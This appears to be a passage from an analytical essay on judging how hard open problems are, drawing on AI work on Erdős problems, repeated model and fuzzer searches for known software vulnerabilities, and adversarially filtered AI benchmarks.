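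The largest study of this kind is *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026). In December 2025, they ran a research agent based on Google's Gemini on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and kept 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these.

| Verdict on the 200 answers | Number |
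|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already published | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The agent found five of the eight published solutions in the literature. It worked out the other three itself, and the mathematicians discovered the earlier solutions afterwards. One of these earlier solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without realizing that it answered a question by Erdős. Another problem was a variant of an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

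Of the five new results, two solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. Feng and colleagues thought none would merit its own research paper and some were at the level of graduate exercises. They believe people may well have found these solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. The number of new results had once been nine, but it fell as they searched the literature more thoroughly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later put it at four.

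Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. This is good evidence about those 13 but weak evidence about the other 687, because a model that searches the whole list will solve the easiest problems first. The rest may include some problems that are just as neglected and some that are extremely hard.

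The 50 answers to unintended versions show another reason why problems stayed open. Some of those problems were misworded, either on the website or by Erdős himself, and others used ambiguous terms. In one case, the agent solved a fairly difficult problem exactly as Erdős had stated it, and outside experts then pointed out that he had misstated it. A mathematician who noticed such an error might have left the problem alone.

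An expert can reduce these uncertainties by choosing the problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026, based on their mathematical interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems.

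That doesn't show that the 68 are harder than the average open problem on the website, because nobody has reported how the same model does on the rest with the same budget. But obscurity is a less likely explanation for low scores on this list, since someone who knows the field has judged the problems difficult.

### Problems with a long record of effort

There is direct evidence that experts worked for decades on a few famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The locations of these points determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

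Mathematicians who could not prove the Riemann hypothesis for every zero tried to prove it for as large a share as possible. Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that at least a third of the zeros lie on the critical line. Brian Conrey raised this to two fifths in 1989, and four mathematicians raised it to just over five twelfths in 2020. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a proof for more than two thirds, a result cited in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). An AI-assisted proof settled the full hypothesis in November.

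Each partial result shows that somebody with the right skills had worked on the problem and made progress. Leading specialists took 46 years to get from a third to five twelfths. Such a record is strong evidence that the problem was hard for the people who worked on it, which an "open" label on a website is not. The proof in November doesn't change that, because it came from a different kind of searcher.

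Past attempts at a theorem can also help later ones. If an auditor reads a file and finds nothing, the next auditor usually has to start again. But Levinson's methods were available to everyone who followed him, and AI models can learn from published mathematics too. The chance of success per unit of effort can therefore rise over time, and a century-old problem may be easier to solve than when it was new.

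Some old problems are hard mainly because they have so many possibilities to search. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four. After a team built one of size 428 in 2005, the smallest size without a known example was 668. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists the 668 case among recent AI results. A computer can check such a grid almost instantly, but a 668-by-668 grid has 446,224 entries, far too many to try every combination.

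P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, was still open in early December 2026. The evidence that it is hard goes beyond the many failed attempts since the early 1970s. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that a large family of standard arguments can't settle the question. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich ruled out another family in the 1990s, assuming that certain forms of encryption are secure, and Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson ruled out a third in 2008.

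These theorems explain why the usual methods fail. Without them, we might suspect that people had not tried those methods carefully enough. But the theorems cover only certain methods, and if a proof needs an entirely new idea, they don't help us estimate how long it will take someone to think of it.

### The failed searches behind the successes

People mostly hear about old problems when somebody solves them. Suppose one company runs a model once on an old program and finds a 20-year-old flaw, while another runs a similar model 500 times on each of 200 old programs and finds one such flaw in total. Both could publish the same headline, but the first result suggests the flaw was easy for the model to find, and the second suggests such flaws are rare, hard to find, or both.

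Carlini and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the number of runs and the total cost for OpenBSD. But they chose which flaws to describe in detail because they found them particularly interesting, and most of the others had to stay secret because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. Unusually old or subtle flaws are more interesting than simple mistakes in neglected files, so the published cases could make the typical surviving flaw look harder than it is.

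Another of their tests is more informative because it counts every attempt. They ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, or about one per twelve runs. It also gained full control of ten fully patched programs. Not every crash is a vulnerability, but getting so many from single runs suggests that many bugs that survive fuzzing aren't hard to find for a model that reads code.

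In mathematics too, Feng and colleagues point out, people who say AI speeds up research usually present only the successes and leave out the time experts spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier solutions. In their study, experts had to reject 137 wrong answers to find 13 useful ones. If they had announced their results before finishing the literature search, they would have claimed almost twice as many new solutions.

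Earlier failures are just as hard to count. A mathematician who spends a weekend on an Erdős problem and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing, so a lack of recorded attempts doesn't prove that a problem was neglected. Failures by AI models are easier to record. Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same problems and the same budget, so their results include the problems each model failed to solve and the most it could spend on trying.

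## Experiments that repeat the search for known vulnerabilities

Software researchers can count failed searches as well as successful ones by repeating the search for a known flaw. They take a copy of the program from before the fix, remove anything that gives the flaw away, allow every searcher the same effort and see who finds it. If a model finds the flaw in three of twenty runs, its detection rate is about 15% per run. Researchers can rarely calculate this rate from records of discovery.

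The result depends on how much the researchers narrow the search. If they give the model only the faulty function (a named block of code that does one job) instead of a whole operating system, it still has to recognise the flaw but doesn't have to locate it.

### The dispute over the Mythos flaws

In April 2026, security companies disagreed about how hard it had been to find the old flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had reported in FreeBSD and OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function and told them that it handles network messages and that the sender controls one of the lengths. All eight found the overflow. On the OpenBSD function, only one of eight explained the whole flaw, even though the prompt suggested thinking about numbers that wrap around.

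A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. When Fort repeated the test with seven models, 13 of 19 runs raised a false alarm. The models had correctly described the real overflow in the faulty version, but most of them would have called the function vulnerable whether or not it had been repaired.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a harder test. Semgrep objected that Aisle, Fort's company, had practically described the flaws in its prompts. Semgrep gave five models, including larger ones, the whole file and a general instruction to find the vulnerability. Each model tried each file eight times, and no attempt fully explained either flaw. But the scoring was strict. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed to the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, and Semgrep counted none of them because the model had named a different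 flaw first. A maintainer who read the whole answer would have seen the right function.

Three other tests gave the models an intermediate amount of help. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided the file into pieces, and a separate copy of the model examined each one. Fort's *System Over Model* supplied the whole FreeBSD file and worked examples of memory errors. David and Gervais's *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models tools for reading the code, a general list of problems to look for, and the right file for each of six flaws.

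| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenBSD flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, April | Faulty function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | Faulty function | At least 24 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, in pieces | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| Fort, follow-up | Whole file, with worked examples | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
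| David and Gervais | Whole file | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Semgrep | Whole file | 2 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the companies used different models and definitions of success. In the Semgrep figures, a FreeBSD run counted as a success if it named the right function first and explained part of the mechanism, while an OpenBSD run had to explain all three parts of the flaw.

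Individual models also did much better with less code to read. In eight of Semgrep's runs, Opus 4.6 was given the whole OpenBSD file and never mentioned the right function. When it saw only that function, it explained at least two of the three parts every time. In Vidoc's test, it worked through the file piece by piece and found the flaw in all three runs. The model Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw every time Aisle showed it the function, but missed it in all three of David and Gervais's attempts with the whole file.

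Vidoc's result partly addresses Semgrep's objection. Nobody told the model which piece contained the flaw, so a search that examines every function in turn can reach the right one without a hint. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 pieces, which makes such a search expensive, although Vidoc says it spent less than $30 per file. Examining every piece also gives a model that raises false alarms many more chances to raise them.

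David and Gervais's attempts show that much searching remains even within the right file. The OpenBSD file has 4,461 lines, and the faulty routine takes up 179 of them. In 54 attempts at the six flaws, the three models proposed 53 candidates, and only six were the target flaw. Most of the others were plausible problems elsewhere in the same file. The models settled on one of these early and stopped looking.

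The set-up made this worse, because each model submitted only one finding per file. David and Gervais list one model as Claude Opus 4.7, but its identifier is dated May 2025, so it may have been a much older model. The low scores could therefore understate what good models could do in 2026. None of the six tests included Mythos, so they don't measure its detection rate. Aisle, Vidoc and Semgrep all sell security tools, and each concluded that the system around the model matters a great deal.

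### Misses that disappeared on a second run

A single failed run can make an easy flaw look hard. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent attempt to repeat Aisle's result with the company's scanner and two small models. The scan covered about 50 FreeBSD files, and both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma, one of the two, had reached the right function but cited a safety check that wasn't in the code.

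The author nearly concluded that the models weren't good enough, but both first runs had been unlucky. When he scanned the same file again with Gemma, it found the flaw in all 17 runs. The other model had described the flaw correctly the first time, but the scanner discarded the finding after the model gave mixed verdicts on whether it was real. In repeats of that step, the finding passed 11 times out of 14.

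Repeating a scan takes little effort, but someone has to check the findings. Gemma's first scan of the 50 files produced 30 findings that passed the scanner's own checks. The author read all 30 and found one real defect, unrelated to the flaw he was looking for.

Fort's follow-up also includes a flaw that had been in FreeBSD's networking code for about 26 years. Aisle's scanner had found it with a very small model, and FreeBSD's developers had not yet decided how serious it was. Six models then received the file and found the flaw in 17 of 19 runs. This isn't a typical old flaw, because one that a very small model discovers is likely to be easy for other models. Still, its age didn't indicate how easily these models would find it.

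### Ninety-five flaws and 7,600 runs

In the largest experiment of this kind, also from Aisle, Simecek and colleagues gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 known vulnerabilities. The company's AI system had found all 95 in eight open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL. For each vulnerability, the models received between one and seven files, typically about 900 lines in total. Each model made four passes over the files, then four more with a security briefing, generated beforehand, that described what the code does and where outside data enters it.

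Models could report up to five findings per pass. Another model judged the findings without knowing which model had produced them. It gave credit only if a finding matched the known flaw in location, cause, resulting harm and what an attacker would have to do.

In four passes, the weakest model found 38 of the flaws and the best found 65. Chance had a large effect on these totals. When a model found a flaw in at least one pass, it missed the same flaw in at least one other pass 62% of the time. On average, a single pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found across four passes.

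Even four passes are too few to conclude that a model cannot find a flaw. If a model has a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw on each pass, it will miss the flaw four times in a row 32% of the time. More passes help less than this calculation implies, because a model's passes were not independent and tended to succeed or fail together.

Using several models helped more. Twelve passes split among three of the cheaper models found 70 flaws for $66, whereas the best model found 65 for $128. With the briefing, all ten models together found 84.

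When the models had the briefing, 21 of the flaws were found by all of them and 11 by none. Nine of those 11 were in C programs. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Differences in the kinds of flaws don't fully explain the gap between languages. Among flaws in logins and permissions, an average of 8.1 models found each one in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 in C. Flaws in longer files were also harder to find.

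Simecek and colleagues speculate that the point where untrusted data enters is usually visible in web code, while flaws in C often depend on conditions that build up over many function calls. If so, some of the evidence for the C flaws may lie outside the files the models received, and a searcher who could explore the whole program might find them more easily.

Which flaws every model missed also depended on the instructions. Without the briefing, the models missed 16 flaws in all 40 passes. With it, the same models found six of these but missed one flaw that they found without it. That leaves ten flaws that no model found in any of the 80 passes. If the passes were independent, a flaw with a 4% chance of being found in each pass would have had a 96% chance of being found at least once. But all the models used the same scanner and similar prompts, so the passes weren't independent, and the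 true chance per pass for these ten flaws could be higher than 4%.

Aisle's full AI system had already found all ten flaws in the experiment, so flaws that AI systems tend to overlook are missing from it. Models would probably do worse on a random sample of old flaws. Aisle's employees built the test and its scanner, and nobody checked the automatic judge's decisions by hand. The flaws were public, so some models may have learned about them in training.

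### When repeating a search doesn't help

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found much less variation between runs. They had five configurations of Anthropic's models each examine ten small web applications five times, and compared the results with 44 findings from the rule-based scanner that their company, Snyk, sells. Of the listed flaws that a configuration found at least once, 85% turned up in all five of its runs. In Aisle's experiment, only 38% of successes were repeated in all four passes.

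The applications were tiny, and a report only had to name the right type of flaw to count as a match. The list also contained only flaws that fixed rules can detect, so most of them had familiar forms. The models' other reports were far less stable, and half appeared in only one of five runs.

Some misses were as consistent as the successes. Two configurations, both using Opus 4.6, never reported the listed weakness to forged requests, in which another website makes a user's browser act without the user's consent. The other three configurations reported it every time, so one run of a different model would have found a weakness that a hundred more runs of Opus 4.6 would probably have missed.

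Agreement among runs doesn't prove that a finding is correct. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with database commands, but the code printed those commands without running them. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and this one was probably real.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that selects suspicious code with fixed rules, then examines it with a language model. Ten identical scans of the image library Pillow each produced 125 to 147 findings. Together, the scans flagged 243 different locations, only 56 of which appeared in all ten. The second scan added 32 findings on average and the third added 18.

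The code also contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed. The rules passed only five of them to the model. Repeating the scan would never find the other 16, however easy they might be for the model to recognise, because the rules would not pass them to it.

Even a strong model can miss most flaws of a particular type. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a type of access flaw that lets a user open other people's records, for example by changing a number in a web address. Mythos, which found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, found only 13.9% of these access flaws. Of the 16 other configurations, 14 found more, and Claude Opus 5 found the most, at 38.2%. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security tool, which may explain part of the result.

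### The rising cost of finding more flaws by fuzzing

Researchers ran experiments like these with fuzzers before language models were good at finding flaws. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, used a Google collection of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability. They fuzzed each program in 20 six-hour runs. Fuzzing found one vulnerability within 20 seconds in every run but never found two of the others.

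They also fuzzed more than 260 other programs, and estimated what more machines would achieve by assuming that twice as many machines would do the same work in half the time. By this estimate, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in nearly six hours. But finding additional flaws took many more machines. Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzer found only about as many extra flaws as it had with the previous doubling.

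Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After Google fixes these, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most another five or so in a month. Large programs show the same pattern under ordinary testing, again because the flaws' detection rates vary so widely.

A flaw that survives this much fuzzing must therefore be very hard to reach with that fuzzer, though it may be easy to reach with another. When Böhme asked practitioners for their views, the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of individual bugs isn't fixed. He wrote that better ways of generating inputs, such as giving the fuzzer the grammar of the files a program accepts, can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

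Later evidence on the rule is limited. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines, and suggests that this might threaten the rule. But even if doubling the machines made the search 2.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, each doubling would find only somewhat more flaws, and the number of machines needed for each additional flaw would still grow exponentially. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code that fuzzers reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. That fits the rule, though reaching code is not the same as finding flaws in it.

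### Which flaws still look difficult

The FreeBSD overflow no longer looks difficult. Most models recognise it when given the right function, many find it when given the whole file, and some of the recorded misses disappeared when the search was repeated. The OpenBSD flaw is harder. Most models explained only part of it even when given the right function, although Opus 4.6 found it reliably when it read the file in pieces.

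Two flaws in David and Gervais's test show how a score of zero can be misleading. Both are in the same file of FFmpeg's code for a broadcast video format, so each attempt at one was also a chance to find the other. GPT-5.5 scored zero out of three on one flaw but reported it once while working on the other. Over all six attempts, it found that flaw once and the other twice. With rates that low, a few more attempts could easily change which flaw looks harder.

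There is better evidence that the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is hard to find. It survived heavy fuzzing before Mythos found it, and David and Gervais's three models missed it in all nine attempts, even when given the right file. In six attempts, the two models in Vidoc's test found suspicious code nearby but never the flaw itself. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, all 15 would fail only 3.5% of the time. Fuzzers and language models search in very different ways, so a shared blind spot is a less likely explanation for these failures than it would be for 15 failed runs of one tool.

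Nine attempts also failed to find a flaw in how the Linux kernel coordinates programs waiting for one another. The file containing it has only 518 lines, so the amount of code can't be the main obstacle. The flaw becomes dangerous only through code in other parts of the kernel, and the models were told to focus on that one file. Someone who starts from those other parts could find the flaw more easily.

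The ten flaws that went undetected in all 80 passes of Aisle's experiment are probably hard to find for small models that see only a few files at a time. To test whether they are hard to find more generally, researchers could give stronger models the whole programs and also use fuzzers and human reviewers. If these approaches found most of the ten quickly, the original misses would have been due mainly to the small models and their limited view of the code.

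## Benchmarks built from the questions models fail

Researchers build some AI benchmarks by collecting a large pool of questions, running one or more models on them, and keeping only the questions the models get wrong. They call this *adversarial filtering*. Because they know which models failed, they can test other models on the surviving questions and see whether those models fail too.

A model can also fail a question by bad luck. Suppose every model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A filter model gets about 100 wrong, and these become the benchmark. Other models will score about 90% on it, and so will the filter model if it tries again. Suppose instead that every model always answers the same 900 questions correctly and always fails the other 100. The benchmark again has 100 questions, but every model scores zero. The drop in other models' scores from the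 full set to the benchmark therefore shows how much the models find the same questions hard, although wrong answer keys would cause the same drop.

### How AFLite chooses questions

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a filtering algorithm called AFLite to build a test of common sense. Each question asks which of two people or things fits in a sentence. If Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, for example, who had less time to get ready for school? Crowd workers wrote the questions, and other workers checked them, which left about 53,000. The filtering then went as follows:

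1. The researchers used 6,000 questions to adapt the language model RoBERTa to the task, and then discarded those questions.
2. RoBERTa turned each of the other 47,000 questions into a long list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The researchers trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the questions outside its set.
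4. For each question, they worked out what share of the predictions were correct.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest shares, provided each share was at least 75%, and went back to step 3. They stopped when fewer than 500 questions qualified.

About 12,300 questions remained, roughly a quarter of those that entered the filter.

The classifiers are too simple to reason about a sentence. Apart from lucky guesses, they predict an answer correctly only if it follows a pattern that recurs in other questions. AFLite removed a pair of questions about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks, because it found one of the toys exciting (in one version) or dull (in the other). A program can match "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored" without understanding the story.

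AFLite therefore removes only questions whose answers can be predicted from simple patterns in RoBERTa's representation, and leaves in others that RoBERTa could answer. On the remaining questions, the best model in 2019 still scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people and 50% for guessing.

### The case for filtering

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets, including SNLI. Each SNLI question gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers built three filtered versions of SNLI, one each with representations from a weak, a medium and a strong model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

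| Who answered | No filter | Weak filter (ESIM) | Medium filter (BERT) | Strong filter (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, an older model | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, shown only the second sentence | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Without the first sentence, nobody should score much above the 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa scored 72% without it on the unfiltered questions, so many of them contained shortcuts. For instance, people may use words like "nobody" more often when they write contradictions. Filtering lowered the score to 48.5%, so it removed many of the shortcuts but not all of them.

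Models also relied less on shortcuts after training on the filtered questions. On one part of a separate test, designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, RoBERTa scored 28% after training on all of SNLI, 46% after training on a filtered third of it, and 20% after training on a random third. On some other tests, filtering made little difference.

The table also supports the inference that questions that survive filtering are harder. Even the weak filter lowered RoBERTa's score by 14 points, although RoBERTa is a much stronger model than the filter. Every stronger filter lowered every score further. The filtered training sets were smaller, but that explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset the size of the smallest one.

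But most of the added difficulty was specific to models. Under the strong filter, RoBERTa lost 30 points and people lost 10, so RoBERTa went from 4.5 points ahead of people to 15 points behind. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove questions that are easy for legitimate reasons, as well as those that contain shortcuts.

Filtering with models that are given only part of each question largely avoids this problem. In *ExAct* (2025), a model watches a video of someone practising a skill and picks the expert comment that fits it from five options. *ExAct* first gave several language models the options without the video, and dropped any question that more than a fifth of them answered correctly. These models failed the remaining questions because they lacked the video. Their failure is good evidence that the wording doesn't give the answer away, but it doesn't show how hard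 the questions are for someone who watches the video.

### Eighteen filters and four datasets

Which questions survive depends on the model used as the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the test questions of four datasets, then tested all 18 on every filtered version. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from separate training questions. They repeated the filtering and training with three random starting points and averaged the results.

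In general, the stronger the filter, the lower the other models scored. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied texts, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the other models would have stayed near their original scores. Many of the remaining questions were therefore hard for most of the models, or had labels that differed from most models' answers.

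Scores fell less on the two datasets of common-sense questions, and most models stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these questions were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers found fewer easy ones to remove. In a small exception to the general pattern, the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets when the filter was strong than when it was weak. A weak filter may leave in questions that a stronger filter would remove and that go against the crude rules weak models use.

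Other results show that questions can be especially hard for the model used to filter them. When Phang and colleagues filtered questions with a model and then tested a separately trained copy of it, the copy nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Benchmark makers could therefore unintentionally make a rival model look bad by choosing it as the filter.

The ranking of the other models also changed from one filter to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Each filter may favour some models and handicap others. The changes could also be noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places.

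People also disagreed more about the questions that survived AFLite's filtering. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and the majority's label became the correct answer. They mostly agreed on the questions that AFLite removed in its first round, but their agreement on the survivors fell as the filter got stronger. If three people say that one sentence contradicts another and two say it doesn't, a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether such questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

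Le Bras and colleagues calculated the human scores on SNLI from the same kind of labels, by checking how often individual labellers matched the accepted answer. The fall from 88.1% to 77.8% is therefore another measure of disagreement among labellers, and it doesn't prove that the surviving questions require more thought.

### The penalty for helping to choose the questions

Newer benchmarks often use a panel of models to filter questions. MMLU-Pro, for example, started from MMLU, an older set of general-knowledge questions, and excluded those that more than half of eight models answered correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) used stored answers from many language models to simulate such panels and measure how much being on one disadvantages a model.

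A panel member's vote can never raise its own score on the benchmark. Suppose a panel of four models keeps a question if fewer than half of them solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves a question, the panel keeps it when the fourth model fails and drops it when the fourth model succeeds. The fourth model's vote can therefore only add questions it got wrong and remove questions it got right.

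On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a member of a panel of eight models scored about 4 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. In a panel of 96, the penalty was 0.4 points. When Li scored the members of eight-model panels on the same tasks in a different prompt format, they lost only 1.2 points, so less than a third of the penalty carried over to new answers. The rest may have come from bad luck in the answers they gave when they voted, or from difficulty with the first format.

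When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, models from that family that had not voted also scored slightly lower, by about 0.7 points, than they did with a more varied panel.

Li also looked at the real MMLU-Pro, where Meta's Llama 2 models had four of the eight votes. The results suggest that much of the change in rankings is noise. Among 75 models, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order when only the surviving questions were used, compared with at most 39 for nearly all random selections of the same size. Many of the weaker models scored about 25% on the surviving questions, the score expected from guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in a random selection.

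When Li added models descended from the panel's members, 36 changes in ranking order were too large to attribute to chance. In every one, the model that fell was descended from Llama 2. MMLU-Pro's makers also removed questions in a later review, so the filter may not explain all of these changes. Still, the pattern fits the results of Phang and colleagues. A filtered benchmark can rank capable models fairly well if they are unrelated to the panel, but it is unreliable for weak models and for models related to the panel.

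### Why other models fail the same questions

Models that had no part in the filtering may fail the remaining questions because the questions are hard, or because the models have learned the same mistakes as those used for filtering. Their wrong answers help distinguish these two explanations. If a question is too hard for them, we might expect them to spread their guesses over the wrong options.

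*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on questions with four options, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design.

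In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most popular answer among the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the 305 questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A filter that kept the questions where the most popular answer was wrong would have kept about 48, but at least one model answered 43 of those correctly.

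Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors always rise and fall together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events account for some of the correlation because they make everyone wrong in the same direction, but they affect human forecasters too.

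Many models may fail a question because they all choose the same attractive wrong option, and someone who isn't misled by that option may find the question easy. The models may also all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

### What later models did with the survivors

If a question is hard only for the filter, a better model may soon solve it. This happened to *SWAG* (2018), a test in which a model reads a description of a scene from a video and picks what happens next. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the makers kept those that a filter failed to identify as wrong. The filter combined four simple models that used stylistic features, such as which words appear. The filter's accuracy fell from 60% to almost chance, but BERT, a stronger model from Google, soon solved the test.

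*HellaSwag* (2019) investigated why by using BERT as the filter. With the machine-written endings from SWAG, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because those endings were so unlike human writing. When a better language model wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%. So the SWAG questions had been hard for models that looked only at simple features of style, but BERT could often solve them by noticing which endings a machine had written.

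The questions left after WinoGrande's filtering stayed hard for longer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the best score rose from 79.1% in 2019 to 91.2%, but argues that the rise reflects little progress in common-sense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a more general model that was given only a few examples, later scored 87.5%. A high score on filtered questions can thus come from better reasoning or from shortcuts that the filter's simple classifiers could not use.

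### Writing questions that defeat a model

Researchers can ask people to write new questions that a model gets wrong, instead of filtering existing ones. The writers see at once whether the model failed and can try again if it didn't. They can also look for a model's particular weaknesses and return to them, which a filter can't do because it only chooses from the questions it is given.

Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote in three rounds. In the last two, the writers tried to write questions that RoBERTa would get wrong. On these questions, most models scored near chance, which is about 33%, and the largest ones scored higher. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance, although the tested version was trained differently from the one the writers faced. A model that didn't know the answers would have scored near chance, so the writers must have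 found questions that systematically misled RoBERTa.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also relied on writers for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They asked experts around the world for questions at the limit of human knowledge, and nearly 1,000 contributed. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first had to test their questions on four leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to two smaller or earlier versions of o1. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed.

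The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Expert reviewers then chose the best of these, and the final public set has 2,500. Contributors could submit many questions or variations, so some questions probably got through only because the models happened to fail them.

The four screening models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The highest score came from o1, which had failed every exact-answer question during screening. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers.

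Models that had not taken part did no better. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and an early version of Gemini 2.0 scored 6.6%. This suggests that the questions were hard for leading models in general at that time, or at least that those models had the same gaps. The newer o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images, compared with 7.8% for o1.

### From 8% to 74%

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives April 2026 scores for Claude Mythos Preview of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed 74.2% with tools for the new model.

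The first scores, from January 2025, were for models without tools, so the 8% and 74% scores are not directly comparable. But tools added only about 8 points for Mythos Preview, which suggests that most of the rise came from better models. Some of it could come from public questions appearing in the training data or from models finding the answers online. The Mythos testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there. Phan and colleagues had also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

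The 2024 screening showed that four particular models failed these questions, but not how much better a model would have to be to answer them. It recorded the same failure for a question that needed slightly more knowledge than o1 had as for one that will defeat models for decades. In less than two years, it became clear that most of the exam's questions were closer to the first kind.

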